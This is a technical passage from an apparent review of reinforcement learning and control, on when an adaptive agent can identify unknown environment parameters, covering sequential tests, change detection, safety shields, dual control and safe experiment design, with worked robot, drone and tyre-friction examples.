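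The theorem shows that one sufficiently varied run reveals everything that any set of runs from the same starting state could. It also shows that the part of the system this run determines is unique, even when the whole system is not. Running the same vehicle again from the same state with better-chosen commands would therefore add nothing, but starting it with a sideways push would add new information. The result assumes a linear system and exact measurements of the full state, so a real robot with noisy sensors will generally learn less. Ulusarslan and colleagues also warn that an identification algorithm returns one of the systems consistent with the data, often without indicating that others exist.

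### Logs recorded by different policies

In 2021, Dorfman and Tamar studied identifiability in offline meta-learning, where an adaptive agent learns from recorded logs of many environments and cannot try actions during training. Xie and colleagues cite their work to support the claim that many systems depend on parameters that are hard to identify from limited interaction.

An estimator can also look better than it is if a different policy recorded each environment's log. Suppose the slow balancing robot's log comes from a controller with a gain of 1, and the fast robot's from one with a gain of 0.9. The tilt shrinks to 0.2 of its value per step in the slow log and to 0.5 in the fast log, so an estimator trained on both can separate them perfectly. But it has learned to distinguish the controllers, which happen to match the environments in the logs. If the fast robot is then run with a gain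 of 1, its tilt also shrinks to 0.2 of its value per step and the command is exactly the opposite of the tilt, so the history is identical to the slow log. The estimator therefore misidentifies the fast robot as slow, a failure that its training error does not reveal.

Recording both robots at both gains would expose the problem. The data would then contain identical histories with different labels at a gain of 1, so the training error could no longer fall to zero. Yu and colleagues' correction retrains the estimator on movements made under its own estimates. This helps for a similar reason, but it requires a simulator or a robot to make new recordings.

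### Critical contexts

Whether a confusion matters depends on the return it costs. Xie and colleagues measure this by comparing the best policy for the true context with the best policies for contexts that the agent could mistake for it. In the notation used here,

D(c) = max over c′ in C′ of [ J(π*ᶜ, c) − J(π*ᶜ′, c) ],

where C′ is the set of contexts that produce the same histories as c while the agent follows π*ᶜ. This is the regret from acting on the worst of the plausible mistakes. A context is critical if the gap is large. For the cart with a doubled mass and motor strength, the gap is zero as long as the reward depends only on the cart's motion. It would no longer be zero if the task were to sort carts by weight.

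The main example is a robot arm that has to insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the farther box accepts all of them. The arm earns 1 for every step the peg is in a box, and a 50-step episode leaves time for only one attempt. Treating a large peg as small loses the entire return, while the opposite mistake loses only the reward for the extra steps it takes to reach the farther box. An estimator's average error counts these two mistakes equally.

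The same task has another unknown, how far each command moves the arm. This one is harmless because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the agent can infer it within a few steps, whereas it learns the peg's size only by trying a box. A designer therefore has to test identifiability separately for each parameter. In simulation, a fairly simple way to do this is to run the best policy for each context in all the others, record the lost return, and check whether the histories differ wherever the loss is large.

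### Obstacle size and velocity

Xie and colleagues also compared identification with robust training on a task with one unknown parameter at a time. A point moves past a round obstacle at constant forward speed, and the agent controls only its sideways position y. The reward at each step is

r = 1 − (1 if the point is on the obstacle) − 8|y|,

so the best path passes close to the obstacle without touching it. In one version the unknown is the obstacle's radius, between 0.025 and 0.075. In the other it is the point's speed, between 0.06 and 0.1.

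The agent can work out its speed from a single step, because it sees how far it has moved. The obstacle's radius affects what the agent observes only on contact. A path that stays at least 0.075 from the obstacle's centre produces the same history for every possible radius, so an agent cautious enough to keep that distance learns nothing about the radius. To learn more, it has to pass closer and risk the penalty.

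The identification method estimated the parameter from recent history and aimed for the best average return given that estimate. The robust method received only the initial uncertainty set, the range of contexts it had to treat as possible, and trained on the worst cases within it. The comparison covered 20 new uncertainty sets, and the worst-case return is the lowest among 50 contexts drawn from a set. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* gives these results:

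| Unknown parameter | Identification error | Worst-case return with identification | Worst-case return with robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle size | 0.071 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| Velocity | 0.035 | 37.9 | 37.3 |

Robust training did better than identification when the agent could learn the parameter only by contact, and worse when one step was enough to learn it. The example paths shown for a version with both parameters unknown fit this explanation. In those examples, the identification policy tended to turn too tightly and touch the obstacle, while the robust policy always left enough room for the largest obstacle in the set, even when the real one was small.

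The table gives no unit for the identification errors, but they are presumably rescaled. The radius error of 0.071 cannot be in the same units as the radius, because the whole range is only 0.05 wide and always guessing the middle would never be wrong by more than 0.025. The velocity error of 0.035 would likewise be almost the full width of the speed range, even though one step reveals the velocity. The errors support the ranking of the two parameters if both use the same scaling, but they do not show how far off the estimates were.

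The differences in return are also small. Each step on the obstacle lowers the return by 1, so the robust method's lead of 1.7 equals less than two steps of contact. Contact has no lasting effect in this task, but on a physical vehicle the same mistake could end the episode, and the lead would presumably be much larger.

It is also unclear how much of the robust method's lead came from pessimism. Xie and colleagues ran it with four levels of caution and reported the best result. With both parameters unknown, its worst-case return was highest, at 37.1, when it trained on all the contexts in the set equally, and lowest, at 34.4, when it trained on only the worst quarter. The identification policy may therefore have lost on obstacle size mainly because it relied on an estimate that the data could not support. Xie and colleagues' own algorithm keeps the estimate and tracks its uncertainty, so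 the policy can use what it has learned about speed while still acting cautiously about size.

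## When identification takes too long

An agent's experience may distinguish every context that matters, but too late for the agent to act on the difference. The identification time, which is how long the agent needs to form an estimate reliable enough to act on, has to be shorter than the time left before it must commit to a course of action.

### How much each observation reveals

Suppose a floor has either high or low friction. A sensor reading x has probability density p₁(x) on the first floor and p₂(x) on the second. The logarithm of p₁(x)/p₂(x) measures how strongly the reading supports high friction over low. With natural logarithms, the unit of this evidence is the nat. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average evidence per reading when high friction is the truth:

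KL(p₁‖p₂) = E₁[ log( p₁(X) / p₂(X) ) ].

It is zero only if the two floors produce identical readings.

If readings are independent, their evidence adds up. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describe the classical way to use this. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when the total crosses a threshold. A threshold of log(1/δ) keeps the error probability at or below δ. Since each reading contributes KL nats on average, the agent needs about

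n = log(1/δ) / KL

readings. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent readings, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer on average.

If readings from two floors differ by 0.5 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the divergence is half the squared difference, or 0.125 nats per reading. For an error probability of 0.001, the agent needs log(1000) ≈ 6.9 nats, or about 55 readings. Collecting them takes 0.55 seconds at 100 readings per second and 5.5 seconds at 10. The lower bound of Chatzikiriakos and colleagues gives a similar figure, about 48 readings.

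Lowering the error limit to one in a million only doubles the number of readings, to 111. Smaller differences between contexts add much more time. If the readings differ by 0.25 instead of 0.5, the number quadruples to 221 at the original error limit. A faster sensor helps only as long as its noise is independent from one reading to the next. If each disturbance lasts a twentieth of a second, a 100 Hz sensor delivers only about 20 independent readings per second, and identification takes nearly 3 seconds instead of 0.55.

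With more than two possible contexts, the agent has to rule out every context that requires a different action from the true one, and the one most similar to the true context usually takes longest. Lorden extended Wald's test to this case by running it between every pair of contexts and stopping when one has been accepted over all the others.

### Deciding by a deadline

The figure of 55 readings is an average. Wald's test stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is ambiguous. In this example, roughly one run in twenty lasts more than 110 readings, which may be longer than a robot about to step onto a slope can wait.

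If the robot has to decide after exactly 55 readings, its best rule is to compare their average with the midpoint between the two floors. It will be wrong 3.2% of the time, about thirty times the intended error rate of 0.1%. Reaching the intended rate by a fixed deadline takes 153 readings, or 1.5 seconds at 100 Hz. A designer who divides log(1/δ) by the divergence to check whether a hard deadline allows enough time will therefore underestimate the time needed by almost a factor of three. The estimate is more useful if the robot can still take a safe action at the deadline when the evidence is unclear.

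### Old data after a sudden change

In the cases discussed so far, the context stays the same while the agent collects its readings. After a sudden change, the agent's history contains data from both the old context and the new one.

An estimator could average only the last 50 readings, the length of history that Rapid Motor Adaptation uses. In the example of the two floors, it would be wrong about 4% of the time, however long the robot has been walking, because it discards older readings. A window of 200 readings would lower the error to 0.02% but respond more slowly to a sudden change. The average doesn't cross the midpoint between the two floors until half the window is new, which takes 0.25 seconds with 50 readings and one second with 200. While the window refills, the estimate blends the two floors. If friction falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the average is 0.6 when half the readings are new.

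Training on sudden changes can teach a neural network to rely more on recent data, but the network still has to identify which data are out of date. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt only through their history, without updating their networks. Run and Ding point out that old experience may be obsolete or misleading after a change and become useful again if the earlier conditions return. Deleting the whole history after every change would therefore discard data that could be useful later.

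In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to decide how long a simulated web service should wait before sending a duplicate of a slow request to another server. The best waiting time depended on the workload, so the system trained a separate policy for each workload and switched between them. When workloads alternated very quickly, the system chose the wrong policy because its information was outdated, and performance suffered. Giving each policy the current workload statistics as an input solved the problem, because each policy then also learned to handle workloads other than its own.

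### Delay against false alarms

Instead of relying on a fixed window, an agent can look for the moment of change and discard the data from before it. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If p₀ is the distribution of readings before the change and p₁ the distribution after it, the agent updates a score W with each reading:

Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + log( p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ) ) ).

Before a change, the readings usually count against one, so the score stays near zero. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long period without change does not make the detector slower to react. After a change, the score rises by KL(p₁‖p₀) per reading on average, and the agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

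Noise sometimes pushes the score over the threshold without any change. A higher threshold makes such false alarms rarer but real detections slower. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a simple rule: a threshold of log γ is always high enough. Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay below roughly

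log γ / KL(p₁‖p₀).

CUSUM reaches this limit. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that it is in fact exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every value of γ. For the two floors at 100 readings per second, the formula gives:

| Average time between false alarms | Approximate detection delay |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.70 s |
| 1 hour | 1.02 s |
| 1 day | 1.28 s |

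Reducing false alarms from one per minute to one per day adds less than 0.6 seconds of delay. But no threshold will make this detector useful to a robot that falls within half a second of stepping on ice, unless its sensors can distinguish the floors more clearly.

CUSUM also requires the agent to know what readings to expect after the change. An agent that knows only the old distribution can detect a change, but it then needs more time to identify the new context, which may not last that long. Hamadanian and colleagues tested a general-purpose detector, Model-Based Change-point Detection, on recorded traffic from a production web cluster. The detector learns a model of each environment and infers a change when the current model no longer predicts well. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models. Even after tuning, it could not separate busy from quiet periods in a trace that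 switched quickly between them, because it needs each workload to last for some minimum time.

Their own detector grouped workloads by the arrival rate and size of the jobs, which they knew to be important. On a smoothly changing trace, the system built around it beat a single continually trained policy by 22% on average. They also found that a 10% error rate in the detector did no harm in this application. An error limit of 0.001 would have wasted time there, though the only consequence of choosing the wrong waiting time is a slower web page.

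### Whether a test is worth its cost

An agent can often shorten identification by stopping its task to run a test, but the test takes time or energy. In a made-up example, a delivery drone has a healthy battery with probability 0.7 and a worn one with probability 0.3. The short route is worth 40 if the battery is healthy and 0 if it is worn. The long route has places to land and recharge, so it is worth 25 either way. Before setting off, the drone can hover and measure its battery, which reveals the battery's condition but subtracts k from the value of whichever route it takes.

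| Choice | Healthy battery | Worn battery | Expected return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 40 | 0 | 28 | 25 |
| Long route | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Test, then choose | 40 − k | 25 − k | 35.5 − k | k |

If the drone maximizes expected return, it should test when 35.5 − k is more than 28, which means when k is below 7.5. If it minimizes its largest regret, it should test whenever k is below 15. If it considers only the worst case, it should never test, because the long route guarantees 25 and testing first lowers that guarantee to 25 − k. At k = 10, the drone should take the short route to maximize expected return, test to minimize its largest regret, and take the long route to maximize its worst-case return. A policy built purely for the worst case can fail to gather information even when doing so would lower the return only slightly and the information is probably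 valuable.

The cost k depends on how long identification takes. Suppose the battery readings differ as much as those of the two floors, and each reading lowers the return by 0.1. For a test with an error probability of 0.001, k is then about 5.5, and the test is worth running if the criterion is expected return. A test with a 5% error probability would be better still, because it needs only 24 readings, which makes k 2.4, and its mistakes lower the expected return by another 0.9. If a crash instead meant a return of −1,000, those mistakes would lower the expected return by about 16, and the longer test would be better. If the readings differed by only 0.25, k for the more accurate test would be 22, which is too high under any of the three criteria in the original example.

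### Adjustment speed as a safety constraint

The drone can compare its options in advance because it knows what the test costs and what it will reveal. An agent whose environment keeps changing needs a way to recognize that the next change will be too large or too fast for it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes such a rule for an agent that keeps learning while it acts:

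1. One network summarizes the latest transitions in a latent vector, which serves as the estimate of the current context.
2. Another network forecasts what this vector will be ten updates later. The distance between the forecast and the current vector, A, is the adaptation demand.
3. The adaptation capacity, C, comes from training runs. It is a high quantile of the values of A after which the agent kept its rate of safety violations below a tolerated level.
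4. The ratio ρ = A/C compares the two. When it exceeds 1, the agent expects a larger change than it has previously handled safely.

A ratio above 1 lowers the amount of risk that the agent may take, from its normal limit τ₀ to

τ = τ₀ − λ max(0, ρ − 1),

where λ sets how sharply the limit tightens. A shield then checks each action before the agent carries it out, using quantities such as the gap to other cars and the time to collision. If the predicted risk is above τ, the shield substitutes the least risky permitted action, or a cautious fallback if the limit permits none. The same ratio can also adjust the learning itself, by subtracting a penalty from the reward for risky actions when ρ is above 1.

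Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into highway traffic. The traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. At each step the current regime continued with probability 0.5. Each variant of the method trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation, with 95% confidence intervals. "Early" covers the first 1,000 steps after a switch, "late" covers steps 3,000 to 5,000, and "peak" is the highest rate in any 1,000-step stretch.

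| Variant | Early | Peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The shield clearly reduced violations. The combined method had the lowest early rate, but its interval overlaps with that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. The peak column is hard to trust because the penalty-only and shield-only variants have peak rates below their early averages. This should be impossible, since the peak is the highest rate over all 1,000-step stretches and every early window is one of those stretches. The two columns must therefore come from different data or use different definitions.

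These results provide little evidence about recovery from a change. With a persistence probability of 0.5, a regime lasts two steps on average, so each 1,000-step "early" window contains about 500 further switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows do not isolate single switches. The unprotected agent's early and late rates were almost the same, as expected if both windows sampled the same mixture of regimes.

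### What a ten-step forecast can know

The probability that a regime survives ten steps at this persistence is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If there are only two regimes, both are equally likely at the next step, so the current regime contains no information about the next one. If there are more, and each switch picks one of the others at random, knowing the current regime changes the probability of any regime ten steps later by at most 0.1 percentage points. In both cases, what the agent has just observed makes practically no difference to its best forecast ten steps ahead.

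A forecaster that minimizes squared error would therefore learn to predict the average of all the latent vectors, and the adaptation demand A would measure how far the current estimate is from that average. The rule would tighten the limit in unusual traffic, which may well be sensible, but the tightening would not be based on a predicted change. The agent also could not have reliably estimated such short-lived regimes from readings like those in the friction example, where two steps provide only 0.25 nats of information.

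Tomashevskiy also tried persistence probabilities up to 0.99 and found fewer early violations than without protection across that range, though the size of the improvement varied. At 0.99, a regime lasts 100 steps on average and has a 90% chance of lasting another ten. That gives an agent time to identify the regime, but it still cannot predict when the next random switch will come. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) starts from the assumption that contexts change abruptly and unpredictably, so its method infers when the current stable segment began and bases its belief on that.

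Forecasting is more promising when a change gives some warning, as when a motor gradually heats up. The merging test contains no such change. Tomashevskiy also did not fully analyze task performance, so the safer variants may simply have driven more cautiously. The experiment supports using a shield in fast-changing traffic more than it supports the forecast that controls the shield.

### Compensating without identifying the context

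An agent can sometimes correct its behaviour before it has identified what changed. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues demonstrate this in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) using Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then deployed it without further learning. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might. The policy's performance dropped drastically because its motor commands were now too strong for the looser joints.

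The robot could still use the same gait if something other than the policy computed the torques. In the combined system, the policy outputs desired joint angles, and a low-level controller converts them into torques. After the change, the combined system with a fixed controller performed only slightly better than the original policy. Vernade and colleagues then let the controller adjust itself by model-reference adaptive control, a method that compares each joint's movement with the movement a reference model predicts. They had fitted the reference model to data from before the change.

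In a simplified model of one joint, the effective damping is

2ζω − k,

where ζ is the joint's damping coefficient, ω its natural frequency and k the controller's response to joint speed. With k at zero, halving ζ lowers the damping from 2ζω to ζω, and setting k to −ζω restores it. The controller never needs to know ζ. It observes that the joint moves differently from the reference and changes k in the direction that reduces the difference. It can start with the first error, whereas an agent using Wald's test would wait until it was confident. Vernade and colleagues note that many adaptive controllers can guarantee accurate tracking without persistent excitation, since they learn only what the task requires.

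In the simulation, the adaptive controller restored the robot's performance. But Vernade and colleagues had allowed it to adjust only k, the one setting that a change in damping affects, so they had done part of the identification in advance. They also had to modify the method to cope with the feet hitting the ground, which invalidated its theoretical guarantees. The approach works only while the old gait is still a good one, so it would not be enough for a robot with a broken leg, which needs new joint angles.

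### Recovery by retraining

If the old behaviour no longer works and the agent has no prepared alternative, it has to learn a new one. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) automates both detecting the change and relearning. The agent uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of its environment and trains its policy largely on experience simulated by that model. During deployment, the model predicts observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. When the prediction error for either is more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the agent resumes training, using only data from after the change.

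The detector is simple but not very sensitive. For independent, normally distributed errors, a one-sided limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 740 readings. Detecting a persistent shift of half a standard deviation would take 161 readings on average, while Lorden's formula gives about 53 for CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate. The prediction horizon also adds a delay, because at 20 steps per second a 15-step prediction can be fully checked only after 0.75 seconds.

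Relearning took much longer than that:

| Robot | Change | Time until behaviour stabilized |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (simulated) | Gear ratio of one random joint halved | About 2 minutes |
| ANYmal, four-legged (simulated) | Three motors in one leg limited to a third of their speed | About 4 minutes |
| Model car, 1:10 scale (real) | Transfer from simulation to the real track | About 8 minutes |

The Walker figure averages ten runs, and the ANYmal figure averages nine. In another ANYmal run, the behaviour never stabilized and the method eventually stopped. The car drove acceptably after 8 minutes but needed around 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to regain the reward it had earned in simulation. During the transfer it drove jerkily, often came too close to the walls and crashed.

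Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun in corners. The prediction error rose sharply for the car's rotation, which was the sensor value that mattered, but barely changed when averaged over all the sensor values. The agent adapted by driving more slowly, which took about 10,000 steps.

These times are hundreds of times longer than the 0.4 seconds in which Li's estimator settled after a sudden change. The tasks differ, but Li's policy also had less to learn. It could already walk with a restricted leg and only had to detect the restriction, while Domberg and Schildbach's agents had to learn what to do. A model car can tolerate several crashes in those minutes. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake more than once before it learns to avoid it, which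 often rules the method out for real robots. For an inspection robot with a damaged joint, they suggest adapting only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

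## When learning the parameter requires a risky action

The delivery drone risked only a little time and energy by testing its battery. Other tests can cause the accident they are meant to prevent. A driver can find out how slippery a road is by braking hard, but on ice the car may slide.

### Tyre friction

A tyre produces force by slipping slightly against the road. The force at first grows in proportion to the slip, then peaks and falls as the tyre begins to slide. The peak force divided by the load on the tyre is the friction coefficient, which determines how quickly a car can stop and how fast it can take a bend. Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues (2017), in *Design of tyre force excitation for tyre–road friction estimation*, explain that friction is hard to estimate in normal driving because the tyres work too far below their peak force.

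A standard tyre model, the Magic Formula, shows why. In a simplified form it is

F = D sin( C arctan(B s) ),

where s is the slip, F is the force relative to the load, and D is the peak. For small s, the force is almost exactly BCD × s, so gentle driving reveals the product BCD but not D itself. Suppose D is 1 and B is 10 on a dry road, D is 0.5 and B is 20 on a wet one, and C is 1.5 on both:

| Slip | Force on dry road | Force on wet road |
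|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| 2% | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.641 | 0.462 |
| 8.7% | 0.877 | 0.500 (peak) |

At 1% slip the forces differ by only 2%, although the shortest possible stopping distance is twice as long on the wet road. At 5% slip the difference in force is obvious, but the tyre on the wet road is already using 92% of its grip.

Estimates from gentle driving can be wrong in either direction. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model fitted to low-slip data greatly overestimated the peak. The estimate became accurate only once the data covered the peak. *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a steering test in which the estimate stayed at its initial value of 0.5 for 12 seconds, until the front tyres were slipping enough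 sideways. The estimator then underestimated friction until the force reached its limit. Overestimates are more dangerous because they can make a car leave the road, while underestimates only make it slower than necessary.

Even with newer methods, the main obstacle to identifying friction is getting the data safely. All the methods compared in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) rely on high slip, and according to the paper they are likely to perform worse in ordinary driving. Once the tyres are working hard, however, identification can be very fast. In a simulation in *Quantification of Excitation Required for Accurate Friction Estimation*, an estimator found the new friction level within 0.06 seconds of a sudden drop during braking.

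### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory of such problems in 1960 and called it dual control. According to WordDisk's *Dual control theory*, a controller has to both control the system as well as current knowledge allows and experiment with it to control it better later. These aims can conflict, as they did for the balancing robot.

Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best compromise between controlling a system and learning its parameters. A probability distribution over the unknown parameters becomes part of the state, so the value of an action includes the expected benefit of the information it provides. The calculation is often impractical because there are too many possible distributions, so engineers usually use approximations.

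This calculation easily accounts for an experiment that only lowers the return for a while. A strict safety limit makes the problem harder because it rules out some experiments, perhaps including all the informative ones. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) works out how much any controller can achieve with the remaining experiments.

### Evidence has to come before commitment

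Suppose a device is either healthy (context c) or worn (context c′), and only a healthy device can run at full power without damage. Saligrama's argument has four steps:

1. The same policy must be safe in both contexts. Over T rounds, the probability of any safety violation must be at most η, whether the device is healthy or worn. The policy can still adapt as data arrive.
2. Commitment is the first action after which a worn device has no safe continuation. If the device is in fact worn, committing leads to a violation, so the policy may commit with probability at most η.
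3. The policy has to choose the committing action before it sees the result. That result comes too late to justify the action, so only earlier observations count.
4. Let I be the most evidence, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that any safe policy can collect before commitment. If I is small, healthy and worn devices produce similar records up to that point. A policy that almost never commits on a worn device then cannot commit reliably on a healthy one.

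The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics, makes the last step precise:

P(no commitment | c) + P(commitment | c′) ≥ ½ e^(−I).

The second probability is at most η, so the first is at least ½ e^(−I) − η. Let G be the oracle policy's advantage, meaning the extra return from a healthy device that a policy can earn only by committing. The regret of any safe policy on a healthy device then satisfies

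Regret(π, c) ≥ G × ( ½ e^(−I) − η ) − ζ,

where ζ is a correction for the rare runs that violate the safety limit. If I stays bounded as the deployment gets longer, a fixed share of the oracle's advantage remains out of reach. A better estimator would not help, because I is already the maximum over all safe policies. The argument also doesn't require a linear system or normally distributed noise.

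### A device that heats up

Saligrama's main example is a device with limited thermal headroom, the margin left before it overheats. In each round the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The command reduces the headroom d to

d′ = d − w u²,

where w is the hidden wear. Headroom never recovers, and it must not fall below zero. After each command, a sensor reports w u plus noise.

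Suppose w is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one, the initial headroom is 4, and the noise has variance 1. A healthy device does not heat up, so the oracle always uses full power and earns 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. A controller that has to protect a possibly worn device must keep the sum of u² at or below 4. Its best plan without further information is to use u = 0.063 in every round, which earns about 63.

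The average sensor readings of the two devices differ by u, so each command provides u²/2 nats of evidence. The total evidence before commitment is therefore at most 4/2 = 2 nats. Using more commands at lower power does not raise this limit, since 400 commands at a tenth of full power provide the same 2 nats as four at full power.

Saligrama sets the permitted violation probability η at T⁻², which is one in a million for 1,000 rounds. Committing reliably at that error rate takes about 2 log T ≈ 13.8 nats of evidence. For 10,000 rounds it takes 18.4 nats, but the available evidence is still 2 nats.

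When I = 2, the bound implies that any safe policy loses at least ½ e^(−2), or 6.8%, of the oracle's advantage on a healthy device, however long it waits. The formula is a looser simplification of Saligrama's theorem, and the exact version gives a loss of at least 82% for the same numbers.

For this device the true loss is even larger. Because the noise is normally distributed, we can calculate how well the best possible test performs. If it can misclassify a worn device as healthy in at most one in a million runs, it correctly classifies a healthy device in about 0.3% of runs. A safe controller would therefore almost always keep a healthy device at low power for its entire life.

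### Which assumptions matter

The strict safety limit causes much of this loss. If the operator accepted destroying one worn device in twenty, the same 2 nats would be enough to recognize a healthy device in 64% of runs. Saligrama notes that the theorem also doesn't cover rules that limit the total number of violations instead of their probability in every context, since such rules may allow risky exploration.

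The result also requires that headroom never recovers. In another version of the example, the device cools by a fixed amount per round. If the device above regained 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller could collect 13.8 nats in about 240 rounds without endangering a worn device.

A sensor that measures the remaining headroom instead of the rate of heating can have a similar effect. Once the sum of u² reaches 1, a worn device has one unit less headroom than a healthy one, and this difference is permanent. Each later reading adds half a nat, even if the controller does nothing, so about 28 readings are enough.

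The oracle's large advantage comes from the assumption that a healthy device never heats up. If w were 0.25 for a healthy device, the oracle would have to limit its commands too. It would earn about 126 over 1,000 rounds, only 63 more than the cautious plan, and this advantage would grow in proportion to √T instead of T.

Saligrama also proves that regret grows in proportion to T in a linear control problem with two actuators, one of which uses up a hidden safety margin. The controller doesn't know which actuator does this. It perfectly observes the state it is trying to regulate, but the hidden margin affects only a separate, noisy signal.

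Partial evidence can be valuable when there are more than two possibilities. In one simulation, a fault was slowly pushing one of eight components towards its safety limit. The controller had 36 rounds to inspect components one at a time, then had to divide its protection among those it still suspected. Protecting fewer components let it run the system faster. On average it narrowed the list to 3.6 components and earned 0.389 per round, compared with 0.157 for a controller that protected all eight and 1 for the oracle. It never ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 runs.

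The theorem can show that regret is unavoidable, but a large I does not guarantee that a safe policy will do well. Different contexts may require different experiments, and there may be no single safe policy that can perform them all. The controller may also have enough evidence but no safe way to reach the better mode of operation.

### When a safe experiment can be repeated

Saligrama's positive result uses an example in which braking is both safe and informative. A vehicle starts each episode a distance of 1 from a wall, chooses a speed v, which is also its reward, and brakes fully. The braking strength b is fixed but unknown, between 0.5 and 1.5. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the highest safe speed is √(2b). Each stop gives a measurement of b with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the vehicle then returns to its starting point.

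If b is actually 1, the oracle drives at 1.41. A controller that always assumes the weakest possible brakes drives at 1 and loses 0.41 in every episode. Saligrama's policy instead calculates a confidence interval for b from all the stops so far and uses the lower end. With the settings of the published simulation, its typical speed stays at 1 for about the first 15 stops, then rises to about 1.27 after 100 stops and 1.39 after 5,000.

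This policy's total regret grows no faster than √(T log T). When the number of episodes T increases from 100 to 10,000, this bound grows only about fourteenfold, so the average regret per episode approaches zero. The policy meets the same safety limit, a violation probability of at most T⁻² over the whole run.

The simplest form of online system identification would use the average measurement instead of the lower end of the interval. This average is as likely to be too high as too low, so the vehicle has a 50% chance of hitting the wall in each episode. More data make the collisions gentler but no less frequent. If only the first stop is deliberately cautious, the probability of at least one collision reaches 81% by the tenth episode.

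The positive result depends on favourable conditions. The unknown must be a single constant, and the controller must know that lower values are safer to assume and have a safe value to start from. Every experiment must also be informative and return the vehicle to a state from which it can safely repeat the test. If each stop wore down the brakes, the experiments would use up the safety margin, much as commands use up thermal headroom.

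A car on a straight, empty road could test its tyres in roughly this way, at a speed that leaves enough room to stop even on ice, but a car that has entered a bend too fast cannot.

### Designing safer experiments

Sometimes engineers can separate the informative part of an experiment from the dangerous part. Albinsson and colleagues studied applying extra torque to one or more wheels solely to measure friction, and found that the best pattern depended on the tyre model and the noise. In *Identification of tyre characteristics using active force excitation*, Albinsson, Bruzelius and Jacobson applied opposite torques to the front and rear axles. The two forces largely cancel, so the tyres can carry large forces without disturbing the car's motion. Simulations and experiments showed that the method can estimate friction, although it is sensitive to noise in the wheel-speed measurements. It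 would also be poorly suited to bends, because a tyre near its peak force has little grip left for steering.

An agent can also learn about danger in advance. In 2020, Jesse Zhang and colleagues proposed cautious adaptation, in which the agent first trains in varied environments where failures do little harm. It learns a model that predicts catastrophic states and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. In a new environment, the agent uses the model to avoid actions that might lead to such states. This can prevent accidents if the new dangers resemble the old ones, but Saligrama's bound still applies. A cautious agent will learn nothing if every informative action looks dangerous, because it will avoid them all.

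In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems*, Langschwert, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to design an experiment for estimating a device's parameters. They simulated the Quanser Aero 2, a laboratory device in which two rotors tilt a beam like a seesaw. The agent chose the motor voltage ten times per second for 50 seconds, and a least-squares method then estimated the beam's inertia, the rotors' thrust per volt and the damping. During training, the agent received a penalty for tilting the beam beyond 30 degrees, a severe penalty at 40 degrees or more, and a final penalty for errors in the estimates.

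| Test signal | Inertia error | Thrust error | Damping error | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency sweep, the best conventional signal | 1.43% | 2.65% | 495% | 0 of 100 |
| Agent trained on all three parameters | 1.54% | 0.51% | 198% | 6 of 800 |
| Agent trained on damping only | 0.75% | 0.37% | 190% | 151 of 900 |

The agent trained only on damping gave the most accurate estimates of all three parameters, but its violation rate was 16.8%, compared with 0.75% for the agent trained on all three. Their maximum tilts averaged 36 and 26.5 degrees, respectively. The comparison with the frequency sweep is less informative, because Langschwert and colleagues limited the sweep to 7.2 volts and allowed the agents up to 24 volts.

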